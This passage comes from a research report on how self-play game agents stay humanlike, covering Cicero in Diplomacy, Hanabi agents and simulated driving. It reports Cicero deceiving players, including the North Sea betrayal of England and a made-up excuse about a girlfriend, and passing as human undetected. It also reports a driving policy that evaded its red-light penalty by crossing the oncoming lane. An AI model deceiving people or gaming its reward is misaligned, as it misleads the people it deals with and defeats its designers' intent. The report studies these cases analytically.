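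The search also protects Cicero from a weakness of pure imitation. In one test position, the imitation policy gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the policy gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the policy had learned to treat thanks as a sign of an agreement. The search rejects moves like this when they would clearly hurt the player making them.

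In the league games, a set of 16 classifiers rejected 53% of the messages as likely nonsense. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, and it caught 65% of the contradictions in a test set. A third filter estimates how a message would change the recipient's orders. In sensitive situations, it compares eight candidate messages and discards the three that would serve Cicero worst.

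Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the intent nor the board.

### Which parts learned by reinforcement

| Part of Cicero | How it learned | Reads the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes messages | Imitation | Yes |
| Anchor policy for the search | Imitation | Yes |
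| Model of what people would propose | Imitation | Yes |
| Classifiers that reject nonsense | Telling human messages from corrupted ones | Mostly |
| Policy that suggests orders and predicts bystanders | Self-play with a KL penalty | No |
| Value model that estimates scores | Self-play with a KL penalty | No |

The self-play games contained no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the anchor policy predicted the orders of all seven players jointly. If two players in human games often attack together after talking, the policy's predictions reflect that pattern without using their messages.

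Penalized self-play made Cicero stronger. Its average score in games with six imitation agents was 32.0%, and it fell to 25.8% when Brown and colleagues substituted a value model trained only on human games. This is good evidence that self-play with a penalty can improve an agent that has to cooperate with people. The team never trained the language model to win, so the result is not evidence that humanlike language survives reinforcement learning.

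Self-play from scratch would not have produced English, because English is only one of an enormous number of equally rewarding codes. Lerer and Peysakhovich's signaling game likewise has many equally rewarding codes. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained by self-play did well at their task using language that people couldn't interpret.

### The online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908 unless somebody won earlier. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages.

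Cicero averaged 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The team therefore claims that it scored more than twice the human average, but this comparison slightly exaggerates its advantage because every point Cicero gains comes out of its opponents' scores. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The player ranked first in that group averaged 35% over 11 games.

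The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the team did not tell players when a game included an AI. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected players to treat a known program differently. In earlier games without messages, some people had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. During the league games, no player sent a message suggesting they had noticed an AI, though one said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts. Short negotiations probably helped Cicero pass as human, since people in a hurry also contradict themselves.

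Cicero's cooperation was less humanlike than its score might suggest. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player's unit supported a move that another player then made. Cicero took part in 2.6 such supports per game, while its human opponents took part in 3.5. The orders Cicero had planned before each turn's conversation would have produced 2.1, so talking improved its coordination. The orders of Diplodocus, a strong agent for the version of the game without messages, would have produced 1.6.

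### Tactics or talk?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent ordinary English, some only statements about moves, and some random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centers compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

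An experiment by the Cicero team suggests the opposite. A version of Cicero that neither sent nor read messages averaged a score of 10.5% against six ordinary Ciceros, well below an equal one-seventh share. The two tests used different scores and comparisons, and neither involved people, so they don't establish the value of conversation with human partners.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew that a program was taking part. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games, but Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it were only as skilled as the people. Supply centers are more convincing evidence that it played better. Averaged over the seven countries, Cicero finished with about 6.0 and people with 3.3.

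To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient had not planned the suggested move but then made it.

| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive to people as other people were. Some of that difference may come from people distrusting a player they knew was a program, rather than from the quality of its messages. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "knows what moves to make" but struggles to be convincing and reacts little to what others say.

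The researchers also asked players to identify Cicero. Players' average F-score, which combines the share of their accusations that were right with the share of Ciceros they found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know to look for it. But Cicero held most of the seats, so if the F-score measures how well players identified Cicero rather than humans, a player who accused everyone would get about 0.8. Returning players did better than newcomers, which is stronger evidence that Cicero had recognizable habits.

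### Language models as players

More recent work has general-purpose language models play Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and o1 in games with two to five agents, running each setup once with negotiation and once without. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 models and had selected ones play France in 20 games each against the same opponents. It scored each game as the last year the player survived plus its number of supply centers, with a bonus for winning early. It found that a 24-billion-parameter model could play a game through to a win for about a dollar.

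Scores like this measure success, and a model could do well while negotiating in a way no person would. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many studies of language models focus on how games end and neglect the conversations. It uses a language model to classify the tactics in messages, so that researchers can compare models with people and relate tactics to success. This comes closer to testing humanlike play, although it depends on the classifier recognizing the same tactic in messages written by people and by models.

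### The dispute over honesty

Cicero's designers described it as "largely honest and helpful". Their main safeguard was to base each message on the orders Cicero planned to give at that moment. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind but did not intentionally lie. Andrew Goff, a team member, added that it had only ever "lied" by accident.

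Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the published game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend that sea and, once England believed this, told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing on the attack. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

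The team's explanation about changes of mind predates these charges and doesn't address the North Sea example. Meta later replied that the models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", though this report's only source for that reply is a repost by Prophecy Update (2024). The online essay *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Cicero could in principle have changed its plan between every pair of messages, but rejects that defense as absurd because England was misled either way.

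Cicero's design allows false messages without any plan to deceive:

- Cicero can promise a move, recalculate after the next message and drop the promise without telling anyone.
- The filter for contradictions missed about a third of them in testing.
- Intents cover only orders, so the language model had to imitate people when it talked about anything else. The training games were full of remarks about players' personal lives.
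- The search plans only the current turn. A model of what people would say supplies the orders for later turns, so a promise about next year reflects human habit, not a decision by Cicero.

Cicero does not plan a series of messages in advance, so "premeditated" is probably the wrong word for the North Sea deception. But the team did not aim for complete openness, and the filter that estimates a message's effect on the recipient tends to remove messages that would give away an attack. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some other goal, which doesn't require intent. By that definition, their examples are serious evidence of deception, but because they were selected, they can't show how common it was.

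Wongkamjan and colleagues compared promised moves with actual orders to estimate how often players broke commitments. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of those to Cicero. Only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, and it couldn't detect false promises of a general alliance. Still, the figures don't suggest that Cicero was more deceptive than the people it played. Players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

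An agent trained on human data learns what people do, including things its designers would rather it didn't copy. Cicero's language model learned from players who bluffed and made excuses. The filter for dishonest turns did not change this, because it applied only to the model that labeled messages with intents. The anchor policy likewise learned from the orders people gave after making promises, whether or not they kept their word. Noam Brown, another team member, gave the example of retaliation in the same Reddit session, again under the name MetaAI_Official. When Cicero is certain to lose whatever it does, all its options have the same expected score, so only the pull toward human play guides its choice, and it may retaliate against whoever attacked it.

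## Hanabi and simulated driving: learning to fit in with people

Cicero could do well at Diplomacy through good tactics, even though it coordinated with people less than they did with each other. An agent can hardly do well that way in Hanabi, where all players share one score. Driving is in between, because drivers have their own destinations but all want to avoid a crash. In both Hanabi and driving, some researchers have used human data to make agents fit in with people, while others have changed the training partners or the reward.

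### Hints and private codes

Two-player Hanabi uses 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to play every color in order from 1 to 5 and scores one point for each card played correctly, for a maximum of 25.

Each player holds five cards facing outward, so they can see their partner's cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one color or rank. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard returns one. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero if it loses all three lives.

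There are too few hints to describe every card, so players read more into a hint than its literal content. A person whose partner points out a single red card may take this as advice to play it. Agents trained by self-play can give the same hint any meaning. Two copies of an agent might learn, for example, that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card". This works between the copies, but a human partner would play the red card and might lose a life.

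In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero when they played together, probably because they kept misreading each other's hints and lost all their lives.

Some developers avoid private codes by writing human conventions into the agent as rules. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that people regard such agents as better teammates than learned ones, although learned agents had come to perform slightly better. The best average score a rule-based agent had achieved with people was 15, while pairs of people on the website Hanab.live averaged 17.

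### Search with a human anchor

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, then added a search. A second network predicts the player's own hidden cards. For each legal action, the search plays out the game many times with the imitation policy in both seats and averages the scores. It weighs that average against how likely the imitation policy is to choose the action. The table shows results when both players used this search and always chose their top-ranked action.

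| Lambda | Human moves matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 63.6% | 19.7 |
| 10 | Slightly higher | 22.0 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.9 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.7 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.0 |

Because Hanabi scores go up to 25, a lambda of 10 here corresponds to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, the search improved the score by more than two points, mostly by avoiding blunders that cost the team all its lives. It did not make the play less human, and the small gain in accuracy was within the margin of error.

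Without a penalty, the search matched only a quarter of human moves and barely improved the score. Each player's search assumes that the partner follows the imitation policy, which is false when both players depart from it freely. When only one player searched without a penalty, the team averaged 22.8. So staying close to a shared human policy can help two programs coordinate even when no person is playing.

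### Games with real partners

Hu and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to build piKL3, an agent meant to play with people. They built it in three steps:

1. They ran the penalized search at a range of lambdas to generate 250,000 games of varying skill, then trained a network to imitate them. This human model averaged 21.8 to 22.7 points with itself, depending on the skill setting, compared with 19.7 for the ordinary imitation policy.
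2. They used reinforcement learning to train a best response to the human model. It chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + 0.1 × ln anchor(a), so an action that people choose a hundredth as often has to be worth about half a point more.
3. During games, a search corrects the agent's worst mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Its anchor is the policy from step 2, not the original human one.

The comparison agent was a best response to the ordinary imitation policy, trained without a penalty. Both agents therefore depended on human data.

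In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with piKL3, one with the comparison agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The games were anonymous and in random order.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the comparison agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
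| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The total includes two newcomers. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners for a mixed group than the human experts were. The evidence is weak, because piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the games were independent. The two agents' scores were too close to show which agent was better.

The experts' results also show that how well a player fits in depends on the partner. Experts did very well with each other, probably because they share conventions that circulate in online forums, but badly with beginners. The agents learned from Board Game Arena, where few of those experts play, and their results varied much less with their partners' skill.

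In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the comparison agent, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Hu and colleagues did not test the three steps separately, so it is unclear how much of any advantage came from the penalty.

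### Coordination without human data

Other researchers have tried to prevent private codes from forming. Other-play, an earlier method by Hengyuan Hu and others, stops agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Hanabi's colors are interchangeable, so a code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard" would work just as well with the colors swapped. Other-play discourages such codes, leaving those that treat all colors alike. Some of these could still confuse a person, such as one in which a hint about any color means "discard your oldest card".

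Off-belief learning starts with an agent that relies only on the facts of the game. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes this first level as approximating purely grounded play, which doesn't depend on how other agents behave. The agent at each later level learns to interpret the moves of the one before it, so conventions develop from the literal meaning of hints instead of from accidents of training.

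A third approach, which Strouse and colleagues used in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, first trains a varied set of agents and then trains another agent to work well with all of them. An agent trained with such varied partners should depend less on any one partner's habits.

Hu and colleagues report that most Hanabi agents designed to coordinate with people, but built without human data, score around 16 points with an imitation policy as their partner, while piKL3 and their comparison agent score about 23. They call the comparison unfair because their own agents had learned from human games. A score of 16 is about what people average together online, and far better than the near-zero scores of separately trained self-play agents.

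Scores with imitation policies can also be misleading. PiKL3 averaged about 23 points with its human model but only 17 with the mixed group of real people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a Hanabi benchmark that uses human-like programs as partners, acknowledges that only games with people can fully validate those programs. It calls for methods that make better use of small amounts of human data.

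People can also adapt to the agent if they know what to expect. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) trained Hanabi agents to follow strategies described in ordinary language. People coordinated with these agents much better when they knew the instructions used in training.

### Human-regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied a human penalty to simulated driving. They used nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which self-driving cars recorded on real roads. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the recorded car's final position, and nothing otherwise. It earns nothing for staying in lane or keeping a safe distance. A car that crashes or leaves the road disappears from the scene.

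The anchor was an imitation policy trained on only 30 minutes of driving. Self-play then minimized

(1 − lambda) × PPO loss + lambda × KL(anchor, policy)

where PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and lambda was 0.06. The KL divergence runs in the same direction as in tree search.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the same agent drove every car. In the other, the agent drove one car and the rest repeated their recorded movements.

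| Agent | Goals reached among copies | Collisions among copies | Goals reached among recorded drivers | Collisions among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty made little difference when the agent drove among copies of itself, but it almost halved collisions when the agent drove among recorded drivers. The difference was greatest where paths crossed. In training scenes of this kind, the unpenalized agent collided with recorded drivers 40 to 65% of the time, while the penalized agent's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher among recorded drivers than among copies. The paper's headline figures, 93% of goals reached and 3% collisions, come from the 200 training scenes with copies in every car.

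The penalized agent also drove more like people. In the training scenes, its average distance from the recorded path was 0.54, compared with 1.32 without the penalty and 0.31 for the imitation policy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also tracked the KL divergence from the anchor during training. It stayed small with the penalty but kept rising without it, even though both agents' rewards followed similar curves, so reward alone would not have revealed the drift away from human driving.

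The penalized agent avoided some of the flaws in its data. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, cars left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the actions were imprecise reconstructions from the cars' positions. The penalized agent left the road in 2 to 4% of cases. Stronger penalties increased that rate, however, so the agent did copy some bad actions.

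Recorded drivers are an imperfect stand-in for people because they can't react. If the agent brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may hit it. So some of the collisions in the last column were probably unavoidable.

### Natural driving without human examples

By contrast, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used no human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained a driving policy entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, where its cars covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days. The policy beat the best earlier programs on three driving benchmarks and averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents in simulation. The team also reports that the policy drove realistically when measured against human driving.

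The benchmark results are weaker evidence that the policy fits in with people. Two of the benchmarks use scenes from real traffic, but a rule-based model controls the other cars. In one, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. That is an impressive safety record, but driving among rule-based cars doesn't test whether the policy can anticipate what a human driver will do.

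Much of the reward consists of human road rules, although the team describes it as "minimalistic". Agents earn reward for reaching their goals, staying near the center of the lane and pointing along it. They lose reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or changing acceleration too sharply. Gigaflow's maps add another convention because they already contain lanes, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers had to settle on a side of the road. The simulator randomly mirrored the maps during training, and the policy later did well on a benchmark with both left- and right-hand traffic, so it had probably learned to follow whatever lanes it was given.

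Gigaflow also gives each agent different reward weights, which the other agents cannot see. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Every agent therefore has to cope with unpredictable drivers, much as Strouse and colleagues' agents did with varied partners. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that longer self-play training did not by itself teach agents to drive safely among rule-based cars, with either a simple or a more detailed reward. It credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with solving the problem.

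### Which rules drivers learn by themselves

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward gives 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and subtracts up to 1 for crossing a red light. It has no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, because most stop lines on their map are really yield lines.

The resulting policy often broke the stop-sign rule in tests. The researchers watched 117 violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to yield mostly from the penalty for collisions, since a driver who doesn't yield will sooner or later crash. Stopping at an empty intersection doesn't prevent collisions, so self-play gave the policy no incentive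 to do it.

The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and the policy sometimes avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the others occurred because the training simulator and the test define a violation differently.

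Gigaflow's policy committed almost no violations of either kind on the same benchmark. Sisask and colleagues used smaller networks, far less simulated driving and a different map, so the missing stop-sign penalty may not explain the whole difference. They also note that the Gigaflow paper contains conflicting statements about its stop-line reward.

### How much human data is enough

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used the human penalty again, with a much faster simulator. Their reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, which they contrast with Gigaflow's nine individually tuned reward terms. Each agent trained on about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one graphics processor.

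Among recorded human drivers, the unpenalized agent caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. An anchor trained on ten minutes of human driving reduced this to 1.4%, and one trained on 30 minutes reduced it to 0.7%. Training the anchor on 3 or 30 hours made no clear further difference. The best imitation model, trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The penalty also made the agent leave the road slightly more often, in 1.4% of scenes with the 30-minute anchor, up from 0.6% without the penalty.

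The unpenalized agent differed most from human drivers in how much it hurried. Reinforcement learning usually values a reward less the later it arrives, so an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal will rush there. The unpenalized agent finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the penalized agents. Its crashes were also more serious, with 23% of them above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% with the penalty.

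The imitation model still resembled human driving more closely. It scored 0.755 on a standard realism test, compared with 0.725 for the 30-minute agent and 0.680 for the agent trained without a penalty. More human data did not raise the penalized agent's score, which suggests that the simple anchor was the limiting factor. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large pretrained traffic model as its anchor instead and reports results competitive with the best imitation policies. But Cornelisse and colleagues point out that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's training followed recorded human movements, so the anchor may not fully explain those results.

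### When an anchor is needed

Some human driving habits follow from the physical situation. Any driver who wants to avoid crashes has a reason to yield to an approaching car, so agents can learn to yield through self-play, without data from human drivers. Written rules such as stopping at red lights can go into the reward, provided it has no loopholes. Several recent projects use this approach. *SHRED* (2026), for instance, trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different rewards and physics for each and no human examples.

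A human anchor is most useful for habits that are hard to write down, such as how large a gap to leave or how quickly to reach a destination. Designers can approximate these with extra reward terms, as Gigaflow's designers did, but half an hour of driving data may be easier to obtain than a well-tuned reward. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that a human penalty keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recorded data. That is a real drawback if the goal is to drive better than people, though the penalized agents in both studies clearly outperformed the policies that anchored them.

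In Hanabi, the environment does much less to guide an agent toward human conventions, because many private codes score equally well when the agent plays with copies of itself. An agent can stick to the literal meaning of hints, which any partner will understand, but it then loses much of the information a shared convention can convey. To use the full human convention, it needs information about that convention, whether from recorded games, handwritten rules or a description in words.

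It is unclear whether a detailed reward can fully replace human data in driving. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained by self-play on a bare reward, not with Gigaflow's policy, and their tests used recorded drivers and rule-based cars instead of people who could react.

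## What decided whether humanlike play survived

Some agents moved far from human play as they got stronger, while others stayed close to it. The table lists where each of the main systems used human data, how strong it became, and the best evidence that it played like people. Diplodocus-High, one of these systems, is a version of Diplodocus, the no-press Diplomacy agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained in 2022 by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play.

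| System | Human data at the start | Penalty during training | Human prior or penalty during play | Type of game | Strength reached | Best evidence of humanlike play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | No | Human prior | Two-player zero-sum | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | None published |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | No | No | Two-player zero-sum | Beat top professionals 60–0 | None published |
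| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | No | Two-player zero-sum | Beat Master 89–11 | Matched 49–51% of professional moves (human-trained network: 54%) |
| Maia 1900 with search | Yes | No self-play | Human prior | Two-player zero-sum | Much stronger than Maia alone | Matched 54.3% of moves (Maia alone: 53.2%) |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Yes | No | Two-player zero-sum | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Comments and action rates only |
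| OpenAI Five | No | No | No | Two-team zero-sum | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Players' comments only |
| DORA | No | No | No | Seven players who need allies | 13% among people, about average | Matched 29.1% of orders |
| DNVI | Yes | No | No | Seven players who need allies | 15% among mixed programs | Accuracy fell during training |
| Diplodocus-High | Yes | Yes | Weak penalty | Seven players who need allies | 27% among people, ranked first | Accuracy stayed high; two of three experts found it the most humanlike |
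| Cicero | Yes | Yes | Weak penalty | Seven players who talk | 25.8% among people, top 10% | No player exposed it during 40 games |
| piKL3 | Human model of the partner | Yes | Penalty | Fully cooperative | 17.2 of 25 points with mixed partners | Scores with people |
| Driving agent, 30-minute anchor | No | Yes | No | Separate goals, shared roads | At fault in collisions in 0.7% of scenes | Realism score of 0.725 (0.680 without the penalty) |

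Several of the strongest systems have no published measure of how humanlike their play is, so any explanation rests on a few comparisons. These suggest four factors: the game, whether the penalty for departing from human play continued throughout training, how large that penalty was relative to what the agent could gain, and whether the agent trained with humanlike partners.

### How much the game decides

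AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet it chose the same moves as professionals almost as often as a human-trained network did. DORA also learned without human games, but Jacob and colleagues found that it matched only 29.1% of people's orders in Diplomacy. The imitation policy DipNet matched 61.3%, although in an easier test where it was shown the player's earlier orders for the turn.

Diplomacy's huge number of possible turns doesn't explain this difference, because accuracy was measured on orders for single units. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time, whereas most Go positions have more than a hundred legal moves.

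A likelier explanation is that the value of a move depends much more on what the other players do in Diplomacy than in Go. In Go, a move that throws away a large group is bad against any competent opponent, so every strong player learns to avoid it. In Diplomacy, an order to support a French attack is useful only if France attacks. Players who learn separately therefore tend to arrive at many of the same moves in Go but can settle on different ones in Diplomacy.

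Some of DORA's mismatches with human play were probably mistakes, since experts also criticized its tactics. The same training method produced an agent that beat top players in two-player Diplomacy, which has the same map and orders. Measuring how accurately that agent predicts human moves would help explain the mismatch, because high accuracy would suggest that the extra players cause it.

### Starting weights or a continuing penalty

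The cleanest test of the penalty is the comparison between DNVI and Diplodocus-High in a 2022 study by Bakhtin and colleagues. Both agents had the same network design, started from networks trained on human games, and used nearly the same self-play procedure. The main difference was that Diplodocus-High's search penalized all seven players for deviating from a fixed imitation policy, with lambda drawn at random from 0.01 and 0.1.

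DNVI's accuracy on held-out human games fell as training went on, while Diplodocus-High's stayed high. Diplodocus-High also scored much higher in games with a mixed pool of programs, averaging 28% compared with 15% for DNVI and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of about one point. Human starting weights therefore made little difference to the score, while the penalty raised it substantially. The pool may have favored Diplodocus-High, because five of its eight programs used the same kind of penalized search.

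The accuracy result describes only the policy network without search. That network learned to predict play at a randomly drawn lambda, so about half of its training targets came from searches at lambda 0.1, which stay very close to human play. In real games, the agent searched and chose its orders at lambda 0.0001 after the first turn, so its play may have been less human than the network's.

The experts' opinions are better evidence about the finished agent. Each of the three reviewed seven anonymized games per agent. Two named Diplodocus-High as the most humanlike, and the third named Diplodocus-Low, a version trained with lambda drawn from 0.0001 and 0.1. They disagreed about quality, with one calling Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another calling it very weak.

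Bakhtin and colleagues found that the penalized search helped considerably when the networks had also trained with the penalty. When the networks had only imitated people, it scored no better against the pool than ordinary search did.

In the driving experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues tested the opposite combination, a penalty with random starting weights, so human driving influenced the agent's actions only through the penalty. The agent was still more realistic than one trained without the penalty. More humanlike driving therefore didn't require human starting weights, which had not been enough to keep play human in Diplomacy. No study in either game tested all four combinations of starting weights and penalty.

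### Why self-play drifts

Imitation policies make blunders, so they are not an exact equilibrium, and an agent that starts from one has an incentive to change its play. Each correction it makes in self-play changes the best response for everyone else. Once the agent's copies stop following a human convention, following it no longer earns a reward, so the agent has no incentive to return to it.

This explanation fits the results of games between DORA and DNVI-NPU, the variant of DNVI that kept using the imitation policy to suggest moves during self-play. One DNVI-NPU averaged 3.2% among six DORAs, and one DORA averaged 2.2% among six DNVI-NPUs. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the starting point affects which equilibrium self-play finds, though this remains a hypothesis for the seven-player game.

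A penalty adds a cost that does not disappear when the other players change. For fixed value estimates, a short argument limits how far the agent can move. It could always play the anchor policy and pay no penalty, so the penalty it accepts can't exceed the value it gains by leaving:

KL(policy, anchor) ≤ value gained / lambda

Jacob and colleagues proved a looser version of this limit for their search, with the largest possible reward in place of the value gained. It holds for any number of players. As lambda approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, so nothing in an unpenalized agent's objective prevents it from drifting, though this doesn't prove that it will.

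Bakhtin and colleagues proved a stronger result for two-player zero-sum games: the penalized game has a single equilibrium, and their search converges to it. The penalty therefore removes the arbitrary choice between equilibria. They did not extend the proof to seven players.

### How large the penalty is relative to the gain

Suppose people choose one Diplomacy order a hundred times as often as another. At lambda 0.1, the agent is equally likely to choose either order only if the rarer one's expected score is 46 percentage points higher. The required difference falls to 4.6 points at lambda 0.01 and to about 0.05 points at 0.0001.

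Few single turns can improve a player's expected score by 46 points. This is probably why Jacob and colleagues' search at lambda 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did. The search still scored 1.4 times as much as that policy, probably mostly by choosing among orders that people already found plausible.

In the three-move example from the first section, reducing lambda from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the KL divergence from 0.03 to 3.6. At the same lambda, the agent also departs more often from an anchor that often blunders, because it gains more by doing so.

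Comparing lambdas between games requires accounting for how much a player can gain from a single penalized choice, as well as rescaling the rewards. Diplomacy's search applies the penalty once per turn, to a full set of orders, while AlphaStar's training applied it to thousands of small actions per game.

### Whether the partners are humanlike

An agent loses reward by leaving a convention only if the other players still follow it. In ordinary self-play, the other players are copies of the agent, so they can all change conventions together. Testing the finished agent with people may reveal that its conventions don't match theirs, but the test comes too late to change how the agent plays.

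BRBot shows how well an agent can play when it trains with humanlike partners but isn't penalized for departing from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it in one seat while an imitation policy played the other six. In the 2022 study's tournament with people, its average score was 23%, compared with 13% for DORA and 27% for Diplodocus-High. The standard errors were 3 or 4 points, so BRBot was probably better than DORA, but its difference from Diplodocus-High could be due to chance.

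BRBot's cooperation did not look human. One expert called the agent "very non-human" and said it was "hyperactively" signaling to everyone at once, which defeats the purpose of choosing an ally. Another found that nonsensical support orders were much more common than useful ones. BRBot had learned what worked on an imitation policy, and people reacted differently from that policy.

Training with humanlike partners therefore discourages only the departures from human play that those partners punish. A penalty on departures also discourages those that slightly increase reward or don't affect it. Comparing DNVI with Diplodocus-High can't fully separate the two effects, because Diplodocus-High's penalty applied to every player, which also kept its training partners humanlike.

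Tying separately trained agents to human play can also make them compatible with one another. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports that its penalized Hanabi agents scored consistently when paired with one another, even though their network designs and penalty strengths differed. The two separately trained DORAs, by contrast, did badly together.

### Problems with the comparisons

The accuracy figures in the table count whole moves in Go but orders for single units in Diplomacy, and a single order is much easier to match than a full turn. The human-trained Go network also learned from amateurs, which probably made AlphaGo Zero look closer to professional play than it was.

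Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's accuracy at predicting human moves with search turned off, which made it more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the version that beat Master. In chess, search could raise or lower Maia's accuracy depending on the search settings, so it is hard to guess how search affected AlphaGo Zero's.

Network size also confounds the Go figures, since no human-trained network was as large as the 40-block AlphaGo Zero. Comparing DNVI with Diplodocus-High avoids this problem because they shared a network design.

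Most accuracy tests also use positions from human games, which a strong agent may seldom reach. An agent could match people in those positions but play strangely in the ones it creates. It could also do badly in test positions it would have avoided. Cornelisse and colleagues apply their penalty in the situations the agent reaches, which helps during training, although the anchor may be unreliable in unusual situations.

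### Does staying human cost strength?

Penalizing an agent for departing from human play makes it more humanlike, but not necessarily weaker. If the value estimates are accurate and the other players' behavior is fixed, the penalty can only lower expected reward. In practice, however, value estimates contain errors, agents need to explore, and other players respond.

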